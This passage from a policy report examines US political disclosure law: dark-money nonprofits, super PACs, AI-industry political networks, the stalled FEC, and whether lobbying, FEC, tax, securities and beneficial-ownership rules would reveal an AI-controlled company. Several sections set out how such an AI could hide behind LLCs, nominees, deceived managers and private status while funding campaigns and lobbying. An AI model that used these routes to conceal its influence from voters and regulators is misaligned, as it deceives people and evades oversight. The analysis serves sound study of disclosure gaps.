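Neither the tax code nor the Treasury's regulations give a percentage at which campaigning becomes a group's primary activity, but past practice suggests a ceiling of 40 per cent of the group's spending in a year, according to *Nonprofits Face Uncertainty Over Political Activity Rules* (Tuck, Dickerson and Reid, 2025). The Campaign Legal Center's *Demanding Disclosure from Dark Money Nonprofits (Freedom Path v. IRS)* says the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has at times suggested that nearly half would be acceptable.

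That case began with Freedom Path, a Texas-based nonprofit that spent heavily on a Utah senator's re-election in 2012 and has fought the IRS over its tax status ever since. In September 2025 a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the IRS's standard was unconstitutionally vague. Congress has long forbidden new guidance on the subject as a condition of the agency's funding, as Covington's *Tax Exemption and Constitutional Vagueness* (2025) explains, so the court could not tell the IRS to write a better standard. It asked the two sides for proposals. Freedom Path suggested, among other tests, a limit of 49 per cent, and the IRS suggested that election work should form "no substantial part" of what a group does. Campaign Legal Center (2026) and another watchdog group argued in a brief that neither test had any basis in the statute. At a hearing in May 2026 the government was still urging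 the court not to set a bright-line rule.

The limit applies to the nonprofit as a whole, not to each donor. If the limit is 40 per cent, a group that spends $10 million a year can spend $4 million of it on elections. Outsiders cannot check this during a campaign. According to *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, an article in the AI politics publication Transformer, a 501(c)(4) does not have to reveal how much it has raised or spent until it files its annual return with the IRS.

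### Trade associations and shell companies

A trade association usually pays for an advertisement with its members' dues. An investigator can see the association's name and often a list of its members, which shows what industry the money came from but not which members paid the most or asked for the advertisement. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW, 2012) complained that federal rules let associations such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce spend millions of dollars this way without naming a donor.

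Shell companies, which exist mainly to hold or move money, can obscure the source of a donation even when the donation is reported. A super PAC lists an LLC donor in its report but need not disclose who owns the LLC or what it does. *“Gray Money” Is Fueling a Bipartisan Arms Race for Control of Congress* (Shaw, 2026), an analysis by the newsroom Sludge, found about $140 million in the 2026 election cycle from LLCs and investment vehicles that had disclosed only a company name. Reporters could identify some of the owners, such as the investor George Soros, who owns Geosor Corporation.

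An AI-controlled LLC that had earned its own money could give directly to a super PAC. The super PAC's report would correctly name the LLC as the original source, but it would not show who had decided to make the donation.

### Committees that report after the vote

Super PACs report their donors at fixed intervals, so voters may see an advertisement weeks before they can find out who paid for it. Some form so close to an election that their first donor list is not due until after the vote. Campaign finance lawyers call these pop-up super PACs.

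Campaign Legal Center (2021) filed a complaint with the FEC about 18 political committees whose reports showed that established political groups in Washington had supplied most or all of their money. The complaint argued that the committees should have declared these connections within ten days of forming, as federal law requires of affiliated committees. The donors were easy to find once the reports came out, but by then the information could no longer help voters.

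In 2026 a Republican network used pop-up committees in Democratic primaries. Shaw reports that the nonprofit American Prosperity Alliance gave $35.5 million to a super PAC, Conservative Americans PAC, which financed groups such as Lead Left PAC. These groups promoted Democrats whom Republicans expected to beat in November. Once the committees filed their reports, an investigator could trace the money from Lead Left PAC back to American Prosperity Alliance, but no further, because the nonprofit does not disclose its donors.

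### When must a group name its donors?

A nonprofit that buys its own advertisements may have to name some of its donors, depending on what the advertisements say and when they run. The strictest rule covers independent expenditures, which any group must report to the FEC if it spends more than $250 a year on them. Until 2018, an FEC regulation required the group to name only donors who had given money for the particular advertisement it was reporting. A donor who gave $1 million to help defeat a senator, without mentioning a specific advertisement, could stay anonymous.

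CREW challenged this regulation after Crossroads GPS, a conservative nonprofit, named none of the donors behind its 2012 advertisements. The FEC's *Appeals court affirms invalidation of disclosure rule in Crossroads GPS v. CREW* (2020) recounts the dispute. The agency's six commissioners split 3–3 on whether to investigate, one vote short of the four needed, so CREW sued. A federal district court struck down the regulation in 2018, and an appeals court upheld that ruling in August 2020, almost eight years after the original complaint.

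The courts found that the regulation conflicted with two parts of the statute. One part requires a group to name everyone who gave it more than $200 in a year to influence elections. The other requires it to identify which of those donors wanted to pay for independent expenditures, even if they had no particular advertisement in mind. Donors who support a group's general work without meaning to influence an election can still give anonymously.

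A weaker rule covers television and radio advertisements that name a candidate within 30 days before a primary or 60 days before a general election but do not tell people how to vote. A group must report these too, but need only name the donors who gave money for such advertising. A federal appeals court upheld this rule in a separate case, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Van Hollen v. FEC* page, even though the similar rule for independent expenditures was later struck down.

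A group usually reports nothing to the FEC about an advertisement that avoids phrases such as "vote for" and runs either only online or outside the pre-election reporting periods. NOTUS, a political news outlet, reports that the only public record may be an annual IRS return showing the total amount the group raised.

CREW's victory covered only a small part of the money. According to Massoglia, the direct spending that nonprofits with hidden donors reported to the FEC fell from a peak of about $309 million in 2012 to $43 million in 2024. By then, most of these nonprofits were giving their money to super PACs, which disclose the nonprofit's name but not its donors.

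### How researchers estimate the total

Massoglia's figure of $1.9 billion for 2024 combines four kinds of spending. Nonprofits and shell companies with hidden funding gave $1.3 billion to super PACs, which anyone can calculate from the super PACs' donor lists. These groups also spent $315 million on online advertising, according to databases that platforms such as Facebook and Google publish voluntarily, and $242 million on television, according to a commercial service that monitors broadcasts. The remaining $43 million is direct spending they reported to the FEC. When a group appeared in both FEC reports and the advertising data, Massoglia counted only the larger amount.

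The true total of dark money is probably higher than $1.9 billion. The estimate leaves out many streaming and radio advertisements, and payments to social media influencers, for which no platform publishes data. It also depends on each platform's own definition of a political advertisement. However, the total includes some groups whose backers reporters have identified, because Massoglia counts money as dark when the group itself does not disclose its donors. Nobody can say how much of the total came from companies, because companies, rich individuals and unions can all give to the same nonprofits.

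For 2026, Shaw counted only donations to super PACs and to hybrid PACs, which can also give directly to candidates. By late August, more than 130 nonprofits with undisclosed donors had given these PACs $642 million, or 14 per cent of the money from donations of $5,000 or more that Sludge examined. Sludge included only groups whose nonprofit status it could confirm from tax, state or press records. It left out another $75 million from organisations that appeared to be nonprofits, and the $140 million from LLCs and investment vehicles. Adding both would raise the share to about 19 per cent, but some of those LLCs have known owners.

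Shaw also cites two New York Times estimates. One found that groups with hidden donors supplied nearly a fifth of super PACs' money in 2024, up from about 1 per cent in 2012. The other put dark money in the 2026 midterms at more than $1 billion, including advertisements that nonprofits bought themselves. The estimates cover different kinds of spending and different parts of the election cycle, so they can't show whether dark money rose or fell between 2024 and 2026.

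### Anthropic's gift to Public First Action

In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at the centre of the network that supports stronger AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) said the donation was for public education and policy work and did not mention any restriction on using it in elections. Many journalists assumed that it would pay for campaign advertising. Bloomberg Government (2026) ran the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* that day.

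As a federal contractor, Anthropic was subject to the ban on contractors' political contributions. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* reports that transparency advocates had warned that a contractor might get around the ban by giving to a 501(c)(4). In April a reporter asked Anthropic whether its gift to Public First Action complied with the ban. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the company replied that it had prohibited the use of its money to influence federal elections. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had said so before. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, and Anthropic (2026) stated publicly that Public First Action could not use either gift to help or defeat candidates at any level of government.

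Meanwhile, Public First Action was funding its super PACs. Koltai used FEC filings to trace $24.3 million in payments: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, and $1 million to a third super PAC, Public First. If Public First Action kept to Anthropic's conditions, all of that money came from other donors.

Most of those donors are unknown. On 30 June Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, and a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). If the group's total is right, other donors must have given about $60 million. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised the group in April for hiding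 donors while demanding transparency from AI companies. Public First Action declined to comment on who the donors were.

The table shows what a member of the public could learn from each source.

| Source | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Super PACs' reports to the FEC | Public First Action's name, and the date and amount of each payment | Who gave the money to Public First Action |
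| Public First Action's annual IRS return | How much it raised and spent in the year | Donors' names |
| Anthropic's announcements | Two gifts of $20 million and, from July, the conditions on both | What Public First Action spent the money on |
| Public First Action's statements | More than $80 million raised by 30 June | Any way to check the total, and most donors' names |

Without Anthropic's announcement, the public might never have learned of its gifts. The FEC reports contain much more about people who gave directly to the super PACs. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers April to June, lists $1 million from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, along with his employer, job and an address. The same super PAC received $1 million from Public First Action earlier in the year, and for that donation the filings give only the nonprofit's details. Six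 people who listed Anthropic as their employer, including Amodei, gave $3.15 million of the $3.4 million the super PAC raised in those three months.

Even the publicly reported figures take some work to add up. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which draws on FEC data, lists both "Public First Action Inc" ($12.75 million) and "Public First Action" ($2.65 million) among Jobs and Democracy's donors. Anyone searching for only one name would miss part of the total.

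Anthropic's conditions also have a limited effect, because a gift restricted to education can still increase how much a nonprofit can spend on elections. Suppose that election work can make up at most 40 per cent of a group's spending, and that Public First Action spends all $40 million from Anthropic on education in one year. It could then spend about $27 million of other donors' money on elections, which would be 40 per cent of its $67 million total. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or Public First Action planned the gifts for this purpose, and the group may have had plenty of other money for education.

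The line between education and campaigning is also unclear. Transformer describes a Public First Action ad that said New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Because the ad did not tell anyone how to vote, the IRS would not necessarily count it as election work.

### The nonprofit on the other side

Leading the Future, the rival network that wants lighter regulation, has a 501(c)(4) called Build American AI. When the group launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that it would run ads about legislation while the super PACs worked on elections. Build American AI had about $50 million in cash by August 2026, according to an announcement it shared with Axios, reported in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

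Money moves through the two networks in opposite directions. Public First Action collects money from donors it doesn't name and passes some of it to super PACs. Leading the Future is itself a super PAC, so it has to name its donors, and it gives some of their money to Build American AI. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a database of technology companies' political spending, lists $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman. Readers can therefore identify the main donors behind Leading the Future's election advertising, but not those behind much of Public First's. According to Transformer, Build American AI almost certainly has other donors, but it does not disclose them.

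Some of Build American AI's spending can be traced even though its donors are hidden. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google and Meta data to show that the group had spent at least $500,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up as supporters. That data did not reveal its campaign to pay TikTok and Instagram influencers, who did not tell their followers they were being paid. WIRED uncovered the campaign, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies.

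The Campaign Legal Center has alleged in a complaint that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network sent more than 90 per cent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). If that is true, voters could see who had funded the advertisements but not which firms had made or placed them.

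### How hidden donors come to light

The American Conservative Union, a nonprofit, gave $1.71 million to a super PAC called Now or Never PAC shortly before the 2012 election. CREW later noticed that the nonprofit's tax return described the money as a political contribution that it had received from someone else and promptly passed on. That suggested a breach of the ban on giving in another's name, so CREW filed a complaint. The FEC's investigators traced the money to a company called Government Integrity LLC, and then to a trust behind it. In 2017 those involved agreed to pay a $350,000 fine, about a fifth of the donation.

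Reporters can work faster than regulators, though they can't demand bank records. On 30 June 2026 Manny Rutinel won a Democratic primary for a House seat in Colorado. Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that helps Latino candidates, had spent $1 million on advertisements for him and $1 million against his opponent. The day after the primary, Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed that Public First Action had given Latino Victory Fund $2 million. The advertisements Transformer found were about subjects such as immigration and drug prices, not AI.

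Public First Action confirmed the payment when Transformer asked, and said that Latino Victory Fund had chosen the advertisements itself. The arrangement was legal. Latino Victory Fund would have had to report the donation in July, so Transformer's article revealed it only a few weeks early, and still too late for the primary. Transformer did not say how it had learned of the payment. The people who gave the $2 million to Public First Action remained anonymous.

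Public records can also connect groups that appear to be separate. Three Virginia nonprofits that gave a combined $11.2 million to super PACs in the 2026 cycle had formed within two months of each other and shared a treasurer, Shaw reports. CREW's *Dark money network spending more than ever in 2026 cycle* used FEC reports to trace $33.1 million from 13 linked nonprofits to 31 super PACs. These records can show that the same people run several groups, but rarely who supplied the money.

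It usually takes an insider to reveal where the money came from. Two people who knew about American Prosperity Alliance's finances told The New York Times anonymously that much of its money came from companies, including drug makers. Shaw, who relays the newspaper's account, does not name the companies. If an AI-controlled LLC gave to such a nonprofit, an insider there could reveal the LLC's name and how much it gave, but could identify the AI only if someone at the nonprofit had found out who was making the LLC's decisions.

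## Would today's disclosure rules show that an AI controls the company?

A truthful federal filing would almost never show that an AI controlled a company. Filings can reveal the company's name, its lobbyists and some of its political spending, but most of the rules require the names of people and organisations, and an AI is neither. The main exception is securities law, which would probably require a company with public shareholders to disclose to them that an AI was in charge. A company can avoid that duty by not selling shares to the public.

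### What lobbying reports contain

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires lobbyists to register with Congress and report on their work every quarter. A lobbying firm must register each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter for lobbying, according to the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). A company that employs its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. Both have 45 days to register.

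Under the U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress*, a lobbying registration gives the client's name, address, principal place of business and a general description of its activities. It also names the lobbyists and lists any post in Congress or senior executive branch post they held in the previous 20 years. The quarterly reports add the bills and issues the lobbyists worked on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the money involved, rounded to the nearest $10,000.

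If an AI-controlled LLC hires a lobbying firm, the firm files the disclosure reports and the LLC does not sign them. The firm could truthfully describe its client as an online retailer in Wilmington, Delaware. If an official asks during a meeting, the lobbyist must name the client and say whether it is foreign, but does not have to say who runs it.

The LDA comes closest to addressing control in its rule on affiliated organisations. A registrant must name any organisation, other than the client, that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and actively helps to plan, supervise or control it. The AI directs the lobbying, but the Act's list of organisations includes corporations, foundations, partnerships and unions, not software, and the money comes from the client itself. Even a human owner might go unnamed, because under the U.S. Code this rule does not require information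 about individuals who are members of the client or donors to it.

Suppose an AI earns money through one LLC, which gives $1 million to a second LLC that employs lobbyists. If the first LLC directs the lobbying, the second must name it in its lobbying disclosures, because the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House treat start-up capital that pays lobbyists' salaries as a contribution. The public would then know about both companies, but the disclosures would not show that an AI controls them.

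Lobbying firms must disclose more about a client's foreign owners than about its American ones. In one example from the guidance, a client belongs to a foreign company, which belongs to a second foreign company, which belongs to a third. The lobbying firm must name all three, even if none of them takes part in the lobbying. It does not have to name an American parent that stays out of the lobbying, so an AI would reveal less by forming all its companies in Delaware.

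A trade association must name a member only if the member meets both parts of the affiliation test. Paying dues and attending the annual meeting do not count as active participation, but sitting on the committee that supervises lobbying does. In one official example, a member with a seat on that committee goes unnamed because its dues of $1,000 a month come to less than $5,000 a quarter. An AI-controlled LLC that paid the same dues could help direct an industry's lobbying without being named. If its dues were high enough to meet the test, the association could satisfy the requirement by linking to a membership list on its website, unless the LLC had a substantial share of the control over the lobbying.

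### If the AI writes to Congress itself

If the LLC had no human staff and its AI emailed 200 congressional offices to oppose a bill, the text of the LDA probably would not require the LLC to register.

An organisation must register if one or more of its employees are lobbyists. The U.S. Code defines a lobbyist as "any individual who is employed or retained by a client" for pay, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. It also defines an employee as "any individual" in one of several roles, such as officer or director. The Act does not define "individual", but it lists individuals separately from corporations, companies and other bodies. A court that followed the patent case *Thaler v. Vidal* would read the word to mean a human being. The LLC would then have no employees and no lobbyists, even if its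 AI sent many lobbying emails.

The emails might not count as lobbying contacts. The Act covers electronic messages to officials and has no rule about who must write them, but the messages must be "on behalf of a client". A client is a person or entity that pays another person to lobby, or whose own employees lobby for it. An LLC that pays nobody to lobby does not seem to fit either description.

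Spending a lot of money would not change the result. In another official example, a law firm has two lawyers working for one client. One makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15 per cent of her time for the client on lobbying, while the other spends 25 per cent but makes no contacts. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, whatever the client pays. A company whose AI ran a $5 million letter-writing campaign would not have to register either.

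A prosecutor could answer that Congress wanted the public to know who was trying to influence its decisions, and that a company should not be able to avoid disclosure by replacing its lobbyists with software. But Congress's stated findings concern "the efforts of paid lobbyists", and nobody pays an AI a salary. Breaking the Act can also lead to prison, and courts usually resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Official guidance cannot extend the Act to AI, because it does not have the force of law. No court appears to have considered the question.

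A company with human staff could also use AI to stay below the 20 per cent limit. A full-time employee works about 520 hours in three months, so 20 per cent is 104 hours. If an AI did the research, drafting and planning, an employee could spend 90 hours meeting congressional staff without counting as a lobbyist. A company run by people could do the same.

Staying below the 20 per cent threshold would not work for a contract lobbyist, because the threshold applies to the time a lobbyist spends on each client, and someone the LLC hires only to lobby spends all of that time lobbying. The company can send its own emails without registering, but once it pays a former Senate aide to arrange meetings, its name will normally appear in a public database.

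Other kinds of paid influence require no lobbying report, even when people do all the work. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) lists social media influencers, polling, public relations, paid grassroots campaigns and private strategic advice from former legislators as largely exempt. Written comments in a public rulemaking are also exempt, although agencies usually publish them with the name the sender gave.

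### Reports to the Federal Election Commission

A super PAC's treasurer signs its reports to the FEC, so a company that donates to one signs nothing. The treasurer must give the company's name and address and the date and amount of the donation, none of which would show that an AI controls the company.

If the LLC buys its own advertisements urging people to vote for or against a candidate, it must file the report itself. Someone has to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the company did not coordinate the advertisement with a campaign. A zero-member LLC would need to find a person to sign, and that person might question who had hired them. But the certification covers only the company's dealings with candidates, so it would not show who makes the company's decisions.

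FECA requires some companies that buy political advertisements to identify every person who directs or controls their activities, alone or with others. The requirement applies to a company that spends more than $10,000 in a year on television or radio advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election without telling people how to vote.

A zero-member LLC might truthfully name nobody as the person in control, since an AI is probably not a "person" under FECA, and a reporter might notice the blank. A nominee could not truthfully claim to be in control. Managers who didn't know that an AI controlled the company would probably enter their own names and believe they were right. The company could avoid having to say who controls it by advertising online or giving the money to a super PAC.

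### Foreign agents and nonprofits

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. They must describe their agreement with the principal, their activities and the payments they receive, and say whether a foreign government, party or other foreign principal owns or directs the principal they work for. A lobbyist for a Delaware LLC that operates from the United States would have nothing to file under FARA. The law could apply if the AI used a company in the Cayman Islands, but a lobbyist for a private foreign business can usually register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) instead.

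A 501(c)(4) nonprofit that receives the LLC's money must file an annual return with the IRS, signed by an officer under penalty of perjury. The public can see the group's income, spending, directors and grants, but not its donors' names. Since 2020, these groups and trade associations have not had to give the IRS most donors' names either, though they must keep them on record. A tax official who wanted to know whether the LLC had given money would therefore have to ask the nonprofit for its records.

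The return also may not arrive until long after an election. A nonprofit that uses the calendar year must file its 2026 return by May 2027 and can extend the deadline to November 2027, a year after the midterm elections.

An AI could also control a nonprofit directly. The nonprofit's tax return would then come closer to revealing that control, because the nonprofit must state whether it has handed its officers' duties to a management company or another person. An officer who knew about the AI could still answer no, on the ground that an AI is not a person.

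### Companies with public shareholders

A company whose shares trade on a US stock exchange must tell investors far more. Its chief executive, its finance chief and most of its directors must sign the annual report. The company must also name its directors, senior executives and anyone who holds more than 5 per cent of its voting shares. It may not omit an important fact if leaving it out would make the rest of the filing misleading.

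Investors would surely want to know that an AI made all the decisions and that the chief executive could not overrule it. Securities rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or other means. If an AI had that power, a filing that presented the chief executive as the person in charge would be misleading, even if the officers who signed it did so in good faith without knowing about the AI. Shareholders could sue once they found out.

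This is a good reason for an AI-controlled company not to go public. Exchanges also require independent directors and an audit committee, which would bring in more people with the right to ask questions. A company that funds its growth from profits does not need public investors.

Securities law requires companies to disclose little about their political activity. No federal rule requires listed companies to publish all their political spending, and Congress has repeatedly used spending bills to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from adopting one.

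### The exemption for American companies

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was the federal law most directly aimed at anonymous companies. It required most small companies to give the Treasury the name, birth date, address and identity document number of each beneficial owner. A beneficial owner was an individual who owned at least 25 per cent of the company or had substantial control over it. The reports went into a confidential database open to police, tax authorities and, with the customer's consent, banks, but not to voters or journalists.

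In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. Under its interim rule, only companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state must report, and they need not name any American owners. A Delaware LLC therefore doesn't have to file an ownership report, whether a person or an AI controls it. A later administration could withdraw the exemption by making another rule, without Congress.

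Withdrawing the exemption of domestic companies from US beneficial ownership reporting would expose fewer AI-controlled companies than one might expect. LoPucki predicted that a reporting rule would force an algorithmic entity to confess or lie. That is roughly true of a zero-member LLC with no officers, because it would have no individual to report. If the LLC was formed after the start of 2024, it would also have to name the person who filed its formation papers. An investigator could then ask the founder what had happened to the company.

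An AI's nominee might be able to truthfully name themselves on the form as the beneficial owner. Under the Act, a nominee acting "on behalf of another individual" is not a beneficial owner, so a nominee for a human must report that human instead. An AI is not an individual, so this exception does not cover its nominee. A nominee who holds all the shares or has the title of chief executive could then qualify as the beneficial owner despite making no decisions.

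A company whose staff don't know that an AI controls it might not have to report at all. Even before March 2025, the Corporate Transparency Act exempted companies with more than 20 full-time US employees, an American office and over $5 million in annual US revenue. Under those rules, a smaller company would have to report its managers, because of the jobs they held, and any individual who owned a quarter or more of it. It might have to invent such an owner to stay consistent with what its employees believed.

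The table compares the six sets of rules as they apply to a privately held American LLC, except in the row on listed companies.

| Rule | What it reveals | Missed if the LLC has no members | Missed if a nominee fronts it | Missed if staff do not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying Disclosure Act | Client, lobbyists, issues and fees | The lack of members, and all lobbying that the AI does itself | Who instructs the nominee | Who sets the lobbying goals, and all lobbying if no employee reaches 20 per cent |
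| FEC reports | The LLC's name, address and direct donations | That no person chose the recipient | That the nominee did not choose the recipient | That managers' instructions came from an AI |
| Foreign Agents Registration Act | Nothing, if the LLC operates from the US | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Nonprofit tax returns | The nonprofit's officers, income and spending | The LLC's name and its gift | The LLC's name and its gift | The LLC's name and its gift |
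| Securities filings | Directors, executives, large shareholders and important risks | Not applicable, since a listed company has shareholders | Little if truthful, but the nominee would have to confess | The AI, because the officers who sign do not know about it |
| Corporate Transparency Act | Nothing since March 2025 | Everything | Everything, and a restored duty might name only the nominee | Everything, and a restored duty might name only managers |

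### Does anyone check lobbying reports?

Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checks a sample of lobbying reports every year. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO examined 101 quarterly reports and asked the lobbyists for supporting documents. It estimates that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94 per cent of reports and the full list of people who had lobbied in 80 per cent. About 22 per cent of reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's earlier government job.

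Compliance with the rule on affiliated organisations is harder to judge because only four lobbyists in the sample said they worked with one. Three had disclosed it and one had not.

The audit covers only lobbyists who filed reports. The law does not require GAO to look for organisations that should have registered but did not, or to check whether filers reported all their lobbying. A company that let its AI write to Congress and never registered could not appear in the sample. GAO's figures are therefore weak evidence of how much lobbying goes unreported.

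The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House write to lobbyists who miss a report. If a lobbyist does not respond properly within 60 days, the Secretary and the Clerk refer the case to the US Attorney's Office in Washington, D.C. The office had received 12,391 referrals for 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46 per cent of these cases. Many of the other cases concerned people who had left the firm that once listed them.

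A violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $200,000, and a criminal conviction up to five years in prison. The office told GAO that it took no civil or criminal action against lobbyists in 2025. It had one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals for this work, and called on its lawyers as needed. Its full-time investigator had retired that year. The office mostly reminds known lobbyists to file their paperwork, and is not set up to discover who controls a lobbyist's client.

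### The election commission without a quorum

The FEC has stronger tools for finding out who is behind a payment, but it could not open a new investigation from May 2025 until at least early December 2026. *Federal Election Commission*, a Congressional Research Service report (Garrett 2025), describes how the six-member commission fell below the four votes it needs for most important decisions. Two Republican commissioners left, one in January 2025 and one at the end of April, and President Trump dismissed a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub, who disputes that he had the power to do so. That left three commissioners, and a third Republican left in October.

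The commission had lost its quorum three times before, but never for more than about nine months. This time the gap covered most of the midterm campaign, including all the spending by AI companies' super PACs in the 2026 primaries and general election.

Political committees still had to report, and the FEC still published what they filed. Broussard (2026) wrote in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* that staff were also reviewing reports, answering questions and accepting complaints. The FEC inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* adds that staff could continue investigations that the commissioners had already authorised. An AI-controlled LLC that gave to a super PAC in 2026 would therefore have appeared in the public data as usual.

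The commission could not start investigations, settle cases, impose fines, make rules or issue advisory opinions. It could not have opened a new inquiry like the one into Now or Never PAC, or given a company an official answer on how the rules applied to an AI.

Stalled enforcement matters at the FEC rose from 154 to 307 in a year, according to figures from Broussard that Public Citizen relayed. NOTUS's *The FEC’s Investigation Backlog is Growing* reports that some of the investigations date from 2022 and 2023. The FEC has five years to seek a civil penalty, and roughly 100 cases, about a third, are now close to that limit. One stalled complaint accuses former member of Congress Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick of using straw donors. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* found that the agency had imposed no fines in the 2026 fiscal year, compared with about $3.6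 million in 2022. Fines fell every year in between.

The Justice Department could still prosecute crimes during this time because it does not depend on the FEC's commissioners, but it would have had the usual trouble proving intent if only the AI knew about a violation.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) was close to regaining its quorum in early December 2026. Trump had nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February. A Senate committee approved them in a party-line vote on 1 December (Greenwood 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate planned to vote on the evening of 7 December and seemed likely to confirm them (Greenwood 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). Issue One's press release that day, *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, described the quorum as restored,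 but the group issued it before the vote.

With both nominees in place, the commission would have two Democrats and two Republicans. Any decision that needs four votes would have to be unanimous, so either party could block an investigation. The commission was already known for deadlocks when it had six members. It would also have fewer experienced staff. After an earlier gap, the commission faced more than 450 waiting cases and took a year to clear 60 per cent of them, its chair recalled in Campaigns & Elections' *New FEC Chair*. At that rate, about 270 cases a year, clearing the present backlog would take more than a year, and some cases would expire first.

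A working commission would be a threat mainly to an AI-controlled company that broke an existing rule, for example by using a straw donor or by giving while it held a federal contract. Investigators could then demand bank records and question the nominee or the staff. They would have no violation to investigate if the LLC had openly given its own earnings to a super PAC.

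## Which disclosure rules would expose an AI-controlled company?

An AI-controlled company could obey the strongest disclosure laws now in force without revealing its controller. These laws require the company to name the business that earned the money or the people who own the company. A law that required it to name whoever decided to spend the money would be more likely to expose the AI. Anyone who knew about the AI and was asked to sign the disclosure would have to reveal the AI, refuse to sign, or commit a crime by signing a false statement. But a manager whom the AI had deceived could sign in good faith.

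### Source, ownership and control

Suppose an AI-controlled LLC in Delaware earns $5 million from a translation website. If a rule requires the LLC to disclose who first earned the money it spends on politics, the LLC can truthfully name itself, because its customers paid it for translations. If a rule requires it to name the people who own it, and the AI has hired a nominee to be its only member, the LLC may be able to truthfully name the nominee, as under the federal definition of a beneficial owner.

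Ownership disclosure rules would cause more trouble for a company with no human owner. An official might wonder why a zero-member LLC left its ownership form blank, and an identity check could catch an invented owner. The AI could avoid both problems by paying one real person to hold the membership.

Only a rule about control would require the LLC to disclose that an AI runs it. Under such a rule, the LLC would have to state who or what decides how it spends money, and whether any person can overrule that decision. This disclosure is also the hardest to check. Payments can be checked against bank records and ownership against contracts, but a decision may leave no record outside the company's own computers.

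### Arizona's search for the original source

Arizona's Proposition 211, which 72 per cent of voters approved in 2022, is one of the strictest American laws on disclosing the source of political money. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026) explains how it works. The law applies to a group that accepts donations and, during an election cycle, spends more than $50,000 on advertising in statewide campaigns or $25,000 in other campaigns. The group must warn donors that it may use their money for campaign advertising and may have to name them. It must then wait 21 days before using the money that way, unless the donor agrees sooner. Donors who object stay anonymous, but the group cannot spend their money on campaign advertising.

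The group must report everyone who gave more than $5,000 of the money it used, including anyone who gave through an intermediary. Its advertisements must also name the three largest original donors. An original donor is a person who gave their own money or a business that gave its income, so the search ends at the company that made the sales. Voters would see the translation LLC's name on the advertisement and could reasonably think they knew who had paid for it.

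Arizona's disclosure law is weaker when money passes through several groups. Suppose the LLC gives to one nonprofit, which gives to a second that buys the advertisements. The first nonprofit must tell the second where the money came from only if the second asks in writing. The Arizona Supreme Court called this curious because the law doesn't expressly require anyone to ask. Both nonprofits must still keep records for five years, and a state commission can demand them. The LLC could also avoid the law altogether by buying advertisements with its own income, although a separate Arizona rule would require its name on them.

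The law has survived its main court challenges so far. In June 2026 the Arizona Supreme Court rejected the claim that it was invalid in general, with three justices dissenting in part. The court let two nonprofits and two anonymous donors continue to argue that the law violates their own right to free speech under the state constitution. *Appeals court upholds Arizona's anti-dark-money law* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the law in a separate case on 30 September. Other challenges remain, according to *Federal Court Upholds Landmark Campaign Finance Transparency Law in Arizona*, a statement by Campaign Legal Center, whose affiliate represents the law's sponsor. One is a lawsuit by Republican legislative leaders, described in Arizona Capitol Times' *Arizona’s ‘dark money’ law faces challenge from Republican lawmakers*.

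### Similar laws elsewhere in the United States

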